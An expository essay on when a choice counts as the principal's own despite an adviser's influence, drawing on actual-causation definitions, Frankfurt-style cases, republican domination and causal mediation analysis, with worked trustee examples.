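Most current work describes a situation with variables and equations, and then asks what happens when someone changes one variable while holding others fixed. Halpern and Pearl proposed the best-known definition of this kind, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. In Halpern's version, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

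1. X = x and the outcome both occurred.
2. There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if they keep the values they actually had and X takes a different value, the outcome does not occur.
3. No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

If the set in condition 2 is empty, this is ordinary counterfactual dependence. The new part is that we may hold some of the other facts fixed. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) restates the idea as "but for" causation conditional on something true.

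Case C needs three variables, each equal to 1 or 0. R is 1 if the adviser recommends the sale. O is 1 if the trustee does her own analysis, which she does only if no recommendation comes. S is 1 if the fund sells, which happens if there is either a recommendation or an analysis. The equations are

R = 1, O = 1 − R, S = max(R, O).

So in fact R = 1, O = 0 and S = 1.

| Situation | R | O | S |
|---|---|---|---|
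| What happened | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No recommendation, and the trustee responds as she would | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No recommendation, and her analysis stays at its actual value | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Condition 1 holds because the recommendation and the sale both occurred. Setting only R to 0 raises O to 1 and leaves S at 1, as in the dependence test. But condition 2 allows us to hold O at its actual value of 0. With R and O both at 0 there is no sale, so condition 2 is satisfied. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) calls such a situation, in which the outcome disappears, a "counterfactual witness". Condition 3 is satisfied because R is a single variable with no smaller part to consider. The recommendation is therefore a cause of the sale.

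The trustee's analysis is not a cause, because it never took place and so fails condition 1. The fact that she did no analysis is not a cause either, because changing O from 0 to 1 leaves S at 1, whether or not R is held fixed.

Hitchcock's *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (2007) uses a model with the same equations, in which an assassin poisons a victim's coffee and a backup would have done it otherwise. Holding the backup's inaction fixed reveals the cause. If the assassin had not poisoned the coffee and the backup still had not, the victim would have lived. Likewise, if the adviser had not recommended the sale and the trustee still had not opened the accounts, the fund would not have sold.

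That second sentence describes a trustee who gets no advice and does nothing, though she would have acted even without advice. Halpern and Pass admit that fixing facts in this way can seem ad hoc at first. Its purpose is to isolate the process that actually led to the sale, not to predict what she would have done. The situation described also could have happened without a miracle, since the trustee might have been ill that week. Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of causation is the right one, and hopes only to show that this one is useful.

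The third row of the table is the same whatever the trustee's analysis would have concluded. The recommendation is a cause if the analysis would have favoured keeping the building (case B), and also if it would have favoured selling (case C). An investigator can therefore reach a verdict without knowing what the trustee would have chosen alone, as long as it is clear that she did no analysis and that the building would not have been sold unless someone decided to sell it. *Causes and Explanations* makes a related point about evidence. To show in court that one gunman's shot killed the victim and another's did not, a lawyer presents evidence that would have been different if the other shot had been fatal, such as the side on which the bullet entered. The trustee's unopened accounts are the same kind of evidence, because she would have opened them to do the analysis.

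The repair misses takeovers in which the adviser recommends doing nothing. Suppose the adviser writes "keep the building", and the trustee files the letter unread. Without the letter, she would have gone through the figures and kept the building too. If we remove the recommendation and hold her analysis at 0, the fund still keeps the building, because that is what happens when nobody acts. So the recommendation doesn't count as a cause of the outcome, even though she exercised no more judgment than in case C.

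The versions of the definition disagree about overdetermined cases. Let R₁ and R₂ be the surveyor's and the broker's letters and S the sale, with S = max(R₁, R₂). Under Halpern's version, neither letter alone is a cause, because the sale still happens when the other letter is held at its actual value of 1. The two letters together are a cause, and each is "part of a cause". The earlier Halpern–Pearl versions count each letter as a cause in its own right, because they allow an investigator to set the other letter to 0, a value it did not have. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (2026) calls this verdict intuitive, though Lewis thought that such cases produce no clear judgement.

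Halpern shows that a more detailed model can make each letter count as a cause. The model adds variables for whether the sale came about through the surveyor alone, the broker alone or both. "Surveyor alone" and "broker alone" were in fact 0. If they are held at 0 and one letter is removed, "both" also becomes 0 and there is no sale, so each letter is a cause. Researchers are still proposing alternative definitions, and *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) lists several. One group, from the philosopher Sander Beckers, defines a cause as a necessary member of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the outcome.

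The freedom to hold facts fixed also needs a limit. Collins shows that without one, any event can be made to depend on any other. For example, if we hold fixed the fact that the sale and the fall of a leaf in a distant park either both happened or both didn't, the sale depends on the leaf falling. Halpern's definition avoids this by letting an investigator hold fixed only variables that are in the model, but the choice of those variables can change the verdict.

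Even a sensible model can give a doubtful result. In an example of Hitchcock's, an assistant bodyguard puts a harmless antidote in a victim's coffee. To make the assistant look good, a friend then adds poison, which the antidote neutralises. The friend adds it only because the antidote is already there. Given the poison, the victim's survival depends on the antidote, so the antidote counts as a cause of the survival. Many people disagree, because the victim was never in danger. An adviser who arranges a threat to a client's plans in order to be seen averting it would likewise count as a cause of the plans going ahead.

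### The same test on good advice

For case A, let R be 1 if the survey arrives, E be 1 if the second engineer confirms the corrosion, and S be 1 if she sells. She orders the inspection only because of the survey, and sells only if both report corrosion, so

R = 1, E = R, S = min(R, E).

All three variables equal 1. If R is set to 0, E and S also fall to 0, even with no other variable held fixed. The survey is therefore a cause of the sale, and the second engineer's report is too, by the same reasoning.

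No adjustment to the model will clear the adviser here. Halpern proves that whenever an outcome depends counterfactually on a single event, that event is a cause under all three versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition. This is because condition 2 requires only that the outcome depend on the event under some way of holding facts fixed, and holding none fixed is always allowed. A stricter test could replace the dependence test by saying that the principal made the decision if and only if the advice was not a cause of the choice. Every decision that fails the dependence test would also fail this one, so switching to it can only reduce the set of decisions that count as the principal's, as it does in case C.

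| Case | Did she decide, under the dependence test? | Is the advice a cause? | Did she decide, under the stricter test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: reads, checks, changes her mind | No | Yes | No |
| B: signs unread, would have kept | No | Yes | No |
| C: signs unread, would have sold | Yes | Yes | No |
| D: works it out, would have sold | Yes | No | Yes |

The entry for case D assumes that she would have followed her own judgement if she and the adviser had disagreed. If either the adviser's word or her own figures alone would have led her to sell, the advice is part of a cause, and the verdict is less clear.

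The stricter test improves on the original by giving the right results for B, C and D. But if a fund enforced it, it would do more damage than the original, because a trustee could be sure of passing only if she let no survey influence her.

### If preemption is an illusion

All of these repairs assume that the first assassin's shot caused the death. The philosopher Robert Northcott questions such judgements in *Pre-emption cases may support, not undermine, the counterfactual theory of causation*. Northcott defends the simple view that one event causes another if and only if the second depends counterfactually on the first, which implies that a preempting event is not a cause.

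The argument starts from people's inconsistent reactions to two stories with the same structure, in which one sufficient cause forestalls another. In the first, two meteorites fall towards a window, and one breaks it just before the other would have. In the second, a hotel guest hands back an unused coupon for a free drink, and the receptionist, who has plenty more, gives it to a new guest, who uses it. Northcott asked groups of about 40 people whether the earlier event caused or enabled the later one, on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). The average was 2.24 for the meteorite and 5.59 for the coupon.

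Any theory based on structure must therefore reject some of these judgements. Northcott would reject the one about the meteorite, because scientists test for causes by looking for differences, and because knowing a cause in this sense lets people see what they could change to get a different result. The judgement would then be something like an optical illusion. Two sufficient causes rarely occur together, so people are normally right to credit an event of a kind that usually brings about the result. They stop doing so when the story makes it obvious that the result would have happened anyway.

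The evidence is thin, as Northcott acknowledges. The experiments identify some features that affect people's judgements but do not explain them, and the results would fit equally well if people were wrong about the coupon and right about the meteorite. Northcott prefers the opposite reading because it goes with a simpler theory. None of the stories concerns advice, and case C could probably be told so as to produce either reaction. Emphasising the falling rents and failing steel would make the sale seem inevitable and the adviser a mere messenger, while emphasising the unread contract would make it seem that the adviser had sold the building.

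If Northcott is right, though, the recommendation in case C did not cause the sale, and a regulator could not have prevented the sale by removing the adviser. But that would not show that the trustee made the decision, because she did no analysis that could have caused the sale either. Northcott also distinguishes causation from moral responsibility. If two vandals throw bricks and the first breaks a window just before the second would have, the first vandal may be to blame even though, on this view, the first brick did not cause the breakage. So the simple theory of causation could be true and the dependence test could still be wrong about who decided.

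The simple theory can also describe what went wrong in case C. In the model of that case, O = 1 − R: the trustee does her own analysis if and only if she doesn't receive the recommendation. There is no backup or preemption here, so on Northcott's theory, as on Lewis's and Halpern's, the adviser caused her not to judge the sale by recommending it. The survey in case A had no such effect, since the trustee examined it, called in a second engineer and did the calculations. A defender of counterfactual tests can therefore distinguish the two cases without a theory of preemption, by comparing both the trustee's choice and how she reached it, with and without the advice.

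## Does an adviser who could have intervened, but did not, make the decision?

In case C the adviser's recommendation forestalled the trustee's own analysis, which would have led to the same sale. In case E the adviser is the one held in reserve. The trustee goes through the accounts, hires an engineer to inspect the frame, and decides to sell. The adviser also wants a sale, and has a contact in her office who reports which way she is leaning. If she had leaned towards keeping the building, the adviser would have persuaded her to sell. She never does, so the adviser never gets in touch. A *standby adviser* is one who would step in if the principal leaned away from the decision the adviser wants, but does not need to.

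Under the dependence test, the decision in case E is hers, because nobody advised her and so there is no advice to take away. Case E is a problem for a different test, which the first four cases seem to support. Under that test, the decision is hers if and only if she would have chosen differently had her own assessment of the building come out the other way. This makes the decision hers in cases A and D but not in B and C, where she would have signed whatever she thought of the building. Those are the verdicts most people want. But in case E she would have sold even if her assessment had at first favoured keeping the building, because the adviser would have changed her mind. The second test therefore implies that the decision was not hers, although she reached it by herself.

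### Frankfurt's story

Case E adapts a story from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), which argues against the principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. A man called Black wants Jones to do something, but would rather not reveal this unless he has to. He waits until Jones is about to decide, and will intervene only if Jones is clearly going to decide to do something else. He would then do whatever it took, such as making a terrible threat, hypnotising Jones or interfering directly with his brain. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black, even though he could not have done anything else.

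Frankfurt first considers a simpler case, in which a man has already decided to do something when someone threatens him with a harsh penalty unless he does it. Frankfurt holds the man responsible if he acts on the reasons he already had, even though he would have given in to the threat, but not if he panics, forgets his decision and obeys out of terror. The man would have submitted in both versions, so the difference in responsibility comes from what moved him to act.

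Frankfurt's argument still uses a counterfactual, namely that without Black, Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons. In case E, unlike case C, the trustee would have sold for the same reasons that actually led her to sell. An investigator therefore has to find out both whether she would have sold anyway and why she sold.

Frankfurt was writing about responsibility, which is not quite the same as having made the decision. For example, the fund's members could hold the trustee in case B responsible for signing a contract she hadn't read. But in case E, nobody else could have made the decision, since the adviser did nothing. Frankfurt concedes that what Jones ends up doing is not up to him, and that it is only "in a way up to him" whether he does it on his own or because Black steps in.

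### Did she have an alternative after all?

Defenders of the principle used that concession to argue their case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) reviews the debate that followed. Margery Naylor replies that Jones did have an alternative, because he could have refrained from doing the thing *on his own*. Likewise, the trustee could have leaned towards keeping the building, and the adviser would then have had to talk her into selling. John Martin Fischer, who largely sides with Frankfurt, calls such leftover alternatives "flickers of freedom" and thinks they are too slight to matter. If Black had stepped in, Jones would have been a puppet, and it is hard to see how that possibility could make him responsible for what he did freely.

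Fischer's answer is weaker for the trustee, because her adviser would have intervened with an argument. She might have listened to it, checked it and changed her mind for good reasons, as she did in case A, and that would have been a real alternative way of deciding. Still, this alternative doesn't explain why the actual sale is hers. If the adviser had planned to send a hypnotist instead, her alternative would have been much poorer, but she would have done the same work on the accounts and sold for the same reasons.

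A more technical reply concerns how Black knows when to act. Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face might always twitch when he is about to choose one option and never when he is about to choose the other. Similarly, the trustee might always telephone the bank before deciding to keep a building, and this time she has not called. Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet, among others, raised a dilemma about such signs. If the sign guarantees her choice, something had already fixed that choice before she made it, and people who think determinism rules out responsibility will not agree that she is responsible. If the sign does not guarantee her choice, she could still have decided to keep the building without calling the bank, and the adviser would have been too late to stop her, so she did have an alternative.

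Frankfurt's defenders have answers to both halves. Fischer argues that even if earlier events fixed Jones's choice and so excuse him, Black's presence does not, since Black did nothing. Derk Pereboom instead changes the sign that would trigger the intervention. In his example, Joe is deciding whether to claim an illegal tax deduction, and he could decide against it only if a strong moral reason first occurred to him. Nothing fixes whether it will, and he might cheat even if it did. A neuroscientist's device would make him cheat if the reason occurred to him, but it never does, and Joe cheats unaided. Because the device waits for a step Joe must take before deciding not to cheat, it doesn't need a sign that guarantees he will cheat. Critics have objected to this example too, and the encyclopedia reports little consensus.

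The dilemma is a serious problem for anyone trying to prove that responsibility never requires an alternative, but it matters less for the trustee. Suppose the adviser would notice and reverse 95 out of 100 changes of heart. The trustee then has a small chance of keeping the building against the adviser's wishes. If the adviser would reverse 99 out of 100, that chance would shrink to a fifth of what it was. It is hard to believe that her part in the sale would shrink too, since the adviser did nothing in either case.

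The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin rejects Frankfurt's argument, saying in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* (2000) that people who give up the commonsense principle because of these stories have fallen for a bad argument. Vihvelin is one of several philosophers who say that Jones keeps the general ability to choose otherwise, just as a healthy driver stranded in the wilderness without a car still has the ability to drive. On this view, the trustee could have kept the building in the sense that matters. Both sides can therefore agree that the sale in case E was her decision, while disagreeing about whether she needed an alternative for it to be hers.

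### Pettit's doorkeeper

The political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a power can take away someone's freedom even if nobody uses it, so a standby adviser who did nothing may not be as harmless as they have seemed so far. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, takes the idea from the Romans, who considered a slave unfree however much the master allowed. On this account, someone *dominates* another person's choice by having the power to interfere in it more or less at will. In Pettit's example, an employer could fire an employee for speaking out about the government, but lets everyone speak freely at election time. The employee says what they like, but only because the employer permits it.

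Pettit develops the point in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* using Isaiah Berlin's comparison of a free choice to a set of open doors. Berlin held that all the doors must be open, including those the person has no wish to go through. Otherwise a prisoner could become free just by learning to like prison. Pettit agrees, and adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could close a door at will. A doorkeeper who leaves every door open still has what Pettit calls "virtual or standby" control. Berlin's prisoner also shows a problem with the dependence test, since a trustee can pass it every time by coming to want whatever her adviser wants.

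Whether the adviser in case E dominates the trustee depends on how the adviser would have persuaded her. Pettit counts four things as interference: removing an option, replacing it with a worse one (by attaching a penalty, for instance), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An adviser who would have hidden a favourable report on the frame has the power to misrepresent an option, but being ready to show her a true report of corrosion is not by itself evidence of that power. The surveyor on commission, who designs an accurate inspection to bring about a sale, is harder to classify. Pettit counts manipulating someone's understanding as interference, but it isn't obvious that a rational listener who knows how the inspection works has been manipulated.

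It also matters who controls the adviser's power to intervene. If the trustee had asked the adviser to argue with her whenever she wavered, and could cancel the arrangement when she liked, Pettit would not count it as a hindrance to her freedom, because she would control it.

Other philosophers deny that an unused power makes anybody unfree. On the "pure negative" view, which Moen attributes to Hillel Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, people are free to do whatever nobody prevents them from doing. The trustee in case E would therefore lose no freedom. Pettit objects that freedom should not depend on someone else's goodwill. That is a claim about what makes freedom valuable, and it would be hard to settle with more examples.

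Frankfurt and Pettit can both be right, because they answer different questions. Fischer, in *Responsibility and Control* (1982), agrees with Frankfurt that a person can be responsible without having control. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a driving lesson. Sally steers the car to the right, and the instructor, who has a second set of controls, would have turned it to the right if she had tried to go anywhere else. Sally guided the car, but she didn't control where it went. The trustee likewise made the decision but did not control whether the fund kept the building. If the fund's members ask who decided on the sale, Frankfurt's answer is the useful one. If they ask whether to keep working with this adviser, they should worry about what the adviser would have done, which a file containing only unaided decisions will not show.

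In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), Robert Sparrow applies Pettit's account to superintelligent AI. Sparrow argues that even a benevolent system would dominate humanity if it had the power to interfere in people's choices without regard to their interests. Sparrow compares people under such a system to the pets of kind owners.

### When she knows that the adviser is there

The trustee in case E doesn't know about the adviser, and Pettit holds that people can be dominated without knowing it, as long as those who dominate them are aware of their own power. Her ignorance is also why the adviser had no effect on what she did. In case F she does know about the adviser. She wants to keep the building, but she has seen that when a trustee turns down a sale this adviser favours, the adviser writes to the fund's members and calls the trustee reckless with their pensions. She can't face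 the quarrel, so she sells before anyone says anything to her.

She passes the dependence test again. The adviser sent no advice, so removing the advice changes nothing. But if the adviser had not been there, she would have kept the building. Her choice depends on the adviser's presence because of what she expected the adviser to do, and a test that removes only the advice does not detect this.

Political scientists have studied this on the scale of a city. Lukes discusses at length Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which asks why some American cities were slow to make an issue of dirty air. Crenson compared two neighbouring cities in Indiana that were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago acted in 1949, and Gary in 1962. East Chicago had several steel companies, while Gary had been built by US Steel and owed its prosperity to that one company.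 For a long time nobody in Gary raised the issue. Crenson's explanation is that people expected US Steel to object, so its "mere reputation for power, unsupported by acts of power" was enough to keep them quiet. When campaigners did approach the company's executives, they agreed that pollution was terrible but did nothing to help or oppose the campaign. One campaigner thought that an open fight would have achieved more. When Gary finally acted, largely because of the threat of state or federal intervention, US Steel influenced the content of the law without taking any action on it.

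Lukes thinks that anyone who makes a claim like this has to show that people would otherwise have acted differently, and what mechanism led them not to. The first is unusually easy to show in Gary, because people would rather not be poisoned, at least if they can have clean air without losing their jobs. East Chicago also gives some idea of what a similar city did without a single dominant company. The comparison is imperfect, because Gary had a strong party organisation and East Chicago did not, and Crenson thought that strong parties could also hold back the issue. But Crenson later analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities and found that the issue tended not to flourish where industry had a reputation for power.

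Some theorists would say that a company in this position is lucky. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund 2005) examines this view, which Keith Dowding developed from an idea of Brian Barry's. Barry defines luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the amount by which trying raises it. So if the trustee would sell seven times in ten unprompted, and always when the adviser steps in, the adviser's luck is 0.7 and decisiveness is 0.3. Barry measures power by how much opposition a person could overcome. If the trustee were certain to sell anyway, the adviser's decisiveness would be zero, but the adviser would have just as much power. This describes case E well, because the adviser was lucky that the trustee wanted to sell, and powerful because the sale would have happened even if she hadn't.

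Dowding goes further, describing capitalists as "systematically lucky" because the way society is organised often gives them what they want without their having to act. Lukes and Haglund reply that businesses limit what politicians can do simply by operating, because governments depend on the economy to win elections. They add that chance is a poor explanation when outcomes keep matching one group's interests. Case F supports them. The adviser gets the sale without acting, but only because the trustee is afraid of the adviser, and calling that luck would leave out the reason she sold.

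Either domination or dependence can therefore occur without the other. In case E the adviser may dominate the trustee, though her choice does not depend on the adviser. In a variant of case F, the adviser has mellowed, would accept any decision, and has no idea that she is frightened. On Pettit's account the adviser does not dominate her, because someone who is unaware of a power does not dominate anyone with it, but her fear still leads her to sell.

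One way to repair the test is to remove the adviser from the comparison along with the advice. The trustee would then still have sold in case E and would have kept the building in case F, which gives the right verdict on both. (In Gary it is less clear what to remove, since without US Steel there would have been no city.) But the revised test also rules out decisions shaped by influence that nobody would object to. Suppose a trustee knows that a careful surveyor will read her reasons for keeping the building. She doesn't want to look careless, so she has the frame inspected before she writes them, discovers the corrosion and sells. Without the surveyor she would have kept a dangerous building. As in case F, the sale depends on an adviser who never spoke, but this trustee sold because of the corrosion.

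## Can the effect of advice be divided by the route it took?

The trustee who feared a quarrel and the trustee who did not want to look careless both sold because of an adviser who never spoke to them. Their cases differ in the *route*, the chain of steps by which the adviser affected the choice. Statisticians have developed methods for dividing an effect by route, mainly for medicine.

Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) opens with a contraceptive pill suspected of causing blood clots. Pregnancy also encourages clots, and the pill prevents pregnancies, so it may cause clots by one route and prevent them by another. Comparing women who take the pill with women who don't shows only the net effect. Courts face the same problem in discrimination cases. A judge wants to know whether the employer would have hired the applicant had her sex been different and her qualifications the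 same, which can't be determined from overall hiring rates. The dependence test has the same weakness, because it ignores what happened between the advice and the choice.

### Through her judgment and around it

The trustee's decision can be drawn as a diagram with three points: the advice, her judgment that the building is unsound, and the sale. One arrow runs from the advice to the judgment, because a survey can convince her that the frame is failing. Another runs from the judgment to the sale. A third runs straight from the advice to the sale, because she might also defer to the adviser or worry about being blamed for ignoring the letter. This third arrow combines several influences. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains that the "direct" effect covers every pathway that does not go through the chosen intermediate variable.

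Let X be 1 if she gets the advice and 0 if she doesn't, Z be 1 if she judges the building unsound, and Y be 1 if she sells. Write Y₁ and Y₀ for her choice with and without the advice, and Z₁ and Z₀ for her judgment with and without it. E stands for the average over many such trustees, which for a yes-or-no choice is a probability. Pearl defines three effects:

- total effect: TE = E[Y₁] − E[Y₀]
- natural direct effect: NDE = E[Y with X = 1 and Z = Z₀] − E[Y₀]
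- natural indirect effect: NIE = E[Y with X = 0 and Z = Z₁] − E[Y₀]

The total effect is Dahl's M. The direct effect is the effect of giving her the advice while leaving her judgment as it would have been without it. The indirect effect is the effect of withholding the advice but giving her the judgment it would have produced. James Robins and Sander Greenland defined the direct effect in 1992 and called it the "pure" direct effect. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) records that Pearl adopted their definition and changed the name.

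These effects are called "natural" to distinguish them from *controlled* effects, in which an experimenter sets the intermediate variable to the same value for everybody. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and whom the drug helps only if there is aspirin in the body. The drug has no natural direct effect on this patient, because without the drug the patient would not have taken aspirin. It does have a controlled direct effect if someone gives the patient aspirin. The natural effect is the relevant one for the trustee, because we want to know what the advice did given the judgment she would have formed herself.

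In the simplest case, where no other variable affects more than one of the three points, both effects follow from ordinary conditional probabilities:

NDE = Σ_z [P(sale | advice, z) − P(sale | no advice, z)] × P(z | no advice)

NIE = Σ_z P(sale | no advice, z) × [P(z | advice) − P(z | no advice)]

### Two trustees with the same total

Suppose two trustees each get a recommendation to sell. Each stands for a large group of people like her, so that it makes sense to talk about probabilities.

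| | First trustee | Second trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Chance she judges the building unsound, without and with advice | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.3 |
| Chance she sells if she judges it sound, without and with advice | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.5 |
| Chance she sells if she judges it unsound, without and with advice | 0.7, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.9 |
| Chance she sells overall, without and with advice | 0.22, 0.66 | 0.18, 0.62 |
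| Total effect | 44 points | 44 points |
| Through her judgment | 24 points | 4 points |
| Around her judgment | 20 points | 40 points |

Without advice, the first trustee sells with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.22, and with advice, 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.66. The advice makes her 40 points more likely to judge the building unsound, and that judgment makes her 60 points more likely to sell, so 0.4 × 0.6 = 24 points of the 44-point increase come through her judgment. The advice adds the other 20 points whatever she thinks of the building. The second trustee's opinion barely changes, so only 0.1 × 0.4 = 4 points come through her judgment, but the advice makes her 40 points more likely to sell whatever she thinks of the building.

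Neither the dependence test nor Dahl's M can tell these two apart. (Whether 24 points through someone's judgment is a good thing depends on what the advice did to that judgment. The surveyor on commission also worked entirely through the trustee's beliefs about the frame.)

The two parts add up to the total effect here because the advice raises her chance of selling by the same amount whether she judges the building sound or unsound. Consider a third trustee, whose judgment moves from 0.2 to 0.6 like the first one's. If she thinks the building is sound, she sells one time in ten with or without advice. If she thinks it is unsound, she sells three times in ten without advice and nine times in ten with it, perhaps because she won't act on her own doubts until somebody backs her up. Her chance of selling rises from 0.14 to 0.58, which is again 44 points. The formulas give 12 points around her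 judgment and 8 through it, and the remaining 24 arise only when the advice changes both her judgment and how she acts on it.

Whether those 24 points of interaction belong to the indirect or the direct effect is a matter of convention. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2026) describes the two standard ways of dividing a total. One adds the interaction to the indirect effect, so that 32 points run through the third trustee's judgment and 12 bypass it. The other adds it to the direct effect, so that 8 points run through that judgment and 36 bypass it. The two divisions agree only when there is no interaction, so anyone who reports that advice worked "mostly through" someone's judgment should say which division they used.

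The two divisions give different results in Case C, where the intermediate variable is whether the trustee does her own analysis. The total effect is zero, since she sells either way. Under the first division, both parts are also zero. Under the second, the recommendation has an effect of −1 through her analysis, because it removed the analysis that would have led to a sale, and an effect of +1 that bypasses her analysis, because it caused the sale by itself. The +1 comes from the comparison Halpern's definition uses, with her analysis held at its actual value. A zero total can therefore hide two large effects that cancel, as with the pill.

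### What an estimate has to assume

Nobody observes a trustee who has received the advice but still holds the judgment she would have formed without it. To estimate from data how much of the advice's effect took each route, an investigator has to make assumptions, and some are much harder to defend than others.

One assumption is that no hidden factor affects more than one of advice, judgment and choice. The fund can partly ensure this by deciding at random who gets the advice, but that doesn't remove factors that affect both judgment and choice. Suppose half of all trustees are gloomy and half are cheerful. Gloomy trustees judge a building unsound eight times in ten and sell eight times in ten. Cheerful trustees do each two times in ten. Nobody's judgment affects whether they sell. Even so, 68% of the trustees who judge the building unsound will sell, against 32% of the others. An investigator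 who doesn't know that the trustees differ in mood will conclude that judging a building unsound adds 36 points to the chance of a sale.

The problem can be worse if the advice itself creates the common factor. An alarming letter might make a trustee anxious, and her anxiety might affect both how she reads the accounts and how eager she is to get rid of the building. Recording her anxiety does not fix this, because the advice caused it. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) reports a proof by Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Pearl that in most settings the natural effects cannot be estimated when such a factor exists.

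The most disputed assumption concerns situations that never occur together. We calculated the first trustee's 20 points by applying the selling rates of advised trustees, 0.3 and 0.9, to the judgments people would have reached without advice. That is legitimate only if, among trustees who are alike in every recorded respect, how each would act on the advice is unrelated to the judgment each would have reached alone. This could easily be false, because people who spot a bad frame unprompted may be the ones least swayed by an adviser. Statisticians call the assumption *cross-world independence*, and *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) notes that critics object mainly because nobody can verify it, even by experiment. An experimenter would have to both give the same trustee the advice and withhold it. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption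 of causal mediation analysis*, describe a practical setting in which the assumption fails even though the treatment creates no common factor of the kind just described.

We can see how much work it does by dropping it. The chance that two things both happen is at most the smaller of their separate chances, and at least their sum minus one. The first trustee would judge the building unsound by herself with probability 0.2, and with advice and that judgment she would sell with probability 0.9, so both hold with a probability between 0.1 and 0.2. The same reasoning for a judgment of "sound" (0.8 and 0.3) gives between 0.1 and 0.3. Added together, her chance of selling with the advice and her unaided judgment is somewhere from 0.2 to 0.5. The part of the effect that goes around her judgment is then between −2 and 28 points, and the rest, between 16 and 46, goes through it. For the second trustee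 the same calculation puts between −8 and 22 points through her judgment. The ranges overlap, so these bounds don't even prove that more of the effect ran through the first trustee's judgment than the second's. (Such bounds are valid but not always the tightest possible.)

Nabi and Benkeser ask what conditions would make the assumption unnecessary. Their answer is a trait, fixed before treatment, that reveals the judgment someone would reach without treatment. In the trustee's case, everyone with the trait would have to judge the building sound without advice, and nobody lacking the trait could judge it sound, with or without advice. A survey could then change a trustee's judgment from sound to unsound, but never the reverse. Real surveys do both, and Nabi and Benkeser don't claim that their conditions are plausible in most settings.

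A less demanding option is to estimate different quantities, called *interventional* effects, which replace the judgment each trustee would have reached with one drawn at random from those of similar trustees. For the first trustee this again gives 24 and 20, without the cross-world assumption. But these figures describe what would happen if the mix of opinions among trustees changed, and Nabi and Benkeser warn that they may not describe the mechanism by which the treatment works.

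Experiments on advice have a further problem that affects even estimates of the total effect. Fund managers might measure an adviser's effect by showing a trustee the advice for half of her buildings and withholding it for the rest. This assumes that advice on one building doesn't affect what she does about another. Raji and Liu (2025) doubt that assumption in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. They discuss a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a single judge saw a computer-generated risk score for even-numbered cases and none for odd-numbered ones. People like to be consistent, so a judge who sees the score only half the time may decide to ignore it.

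In one of their models, a judge follows the score only once the share of cases that come with one exceeds some threshold. If the threshold is 60%, a trial that shows the score in half of the cases will find no effect, but if the court then introduces the score everywhere, the judge will always follow it. In other versions, judges become less responsive as they see more errors or warnings. These are models and simulations, and the threshold is deliberately simple, but they show that an effect of 44 points measured in one trial may not hold under other conditions.

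### Longer chains and several decision-makers

Dividing the effect between two routes is often not enough. Suppose the adviser sends a report on the frame and an estimate of the repair bill. The report affects the trustee's opinion of the frame, and that opinion and the adviser's estimate both affect what she thinks the repairs will cost. She may sell because of the cost, or because an unsound frame frightens her whatever the repairs cost. How much of the effect runs from her opinion of the frame, through what she thinks the repairs will cost, to the sale?

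Pearl answers this by switching routes off. To work out her view of the cost, we use her new opinion of the frame but pretend that the adviser sent no estimate. To work out whether she sells, we use the resulting cost but her *old* opinion of the frame. This gives the effect along the chosen chain, called a *path-specific effect*. But her opinion of the frame has to take its new value in one step and its old value in the next. Statisticians call such a variable a "recanting witness", and it makes the effect impossible to estimate even if there are no hidden common factors.

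Dividing the effect is more complicated when adviser and principal respond to each other over time. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) studies a case in which an AI system suggests treatments for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a clinician can override each one. Suppose the AI suggested treatment C, the patient died, and, according to the model, the patient would probably have lived if the AI had suggested treatment E. E might be the better treatment. Or the clinician might have overridden E and chosen something that worked, in which case the AI's choice mattered only through the clinician's response.

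A path-specific effect can separate the routes when there is a single decision. To define it, we suppose that the clinician responds as if the AI had suggested E, but that the patient gets C unless the clinician overrides. This approach fails over several rounds. For example, suppose a clinician ignores the AI's suggestions and takes over whenever the patient is in a critical state. The AI's first suggestion can still affect this clinician's later decisions by changing the patient's condition, yet the obvious path-specific effect is always zero. If we instead let the first suggestion reach the patient, we can end up attributing part of the effect to a clinician who never overrides anything.

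Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore imagine three situations. In the first, the AI suggests E and everybody responds naturally. In the second, it suggests C, as it actually did. In the third, it suggests C, the clinician does what they would have done in the first situation, and the AI does what it did in the second. The *agent-specific effect* is the difference between the outcome in the third situation and the actual outcome. Calculating it also requires an untestable assumption that, if we rank the possible states and actions, a higher random draw never leads to a lower-ranked result.

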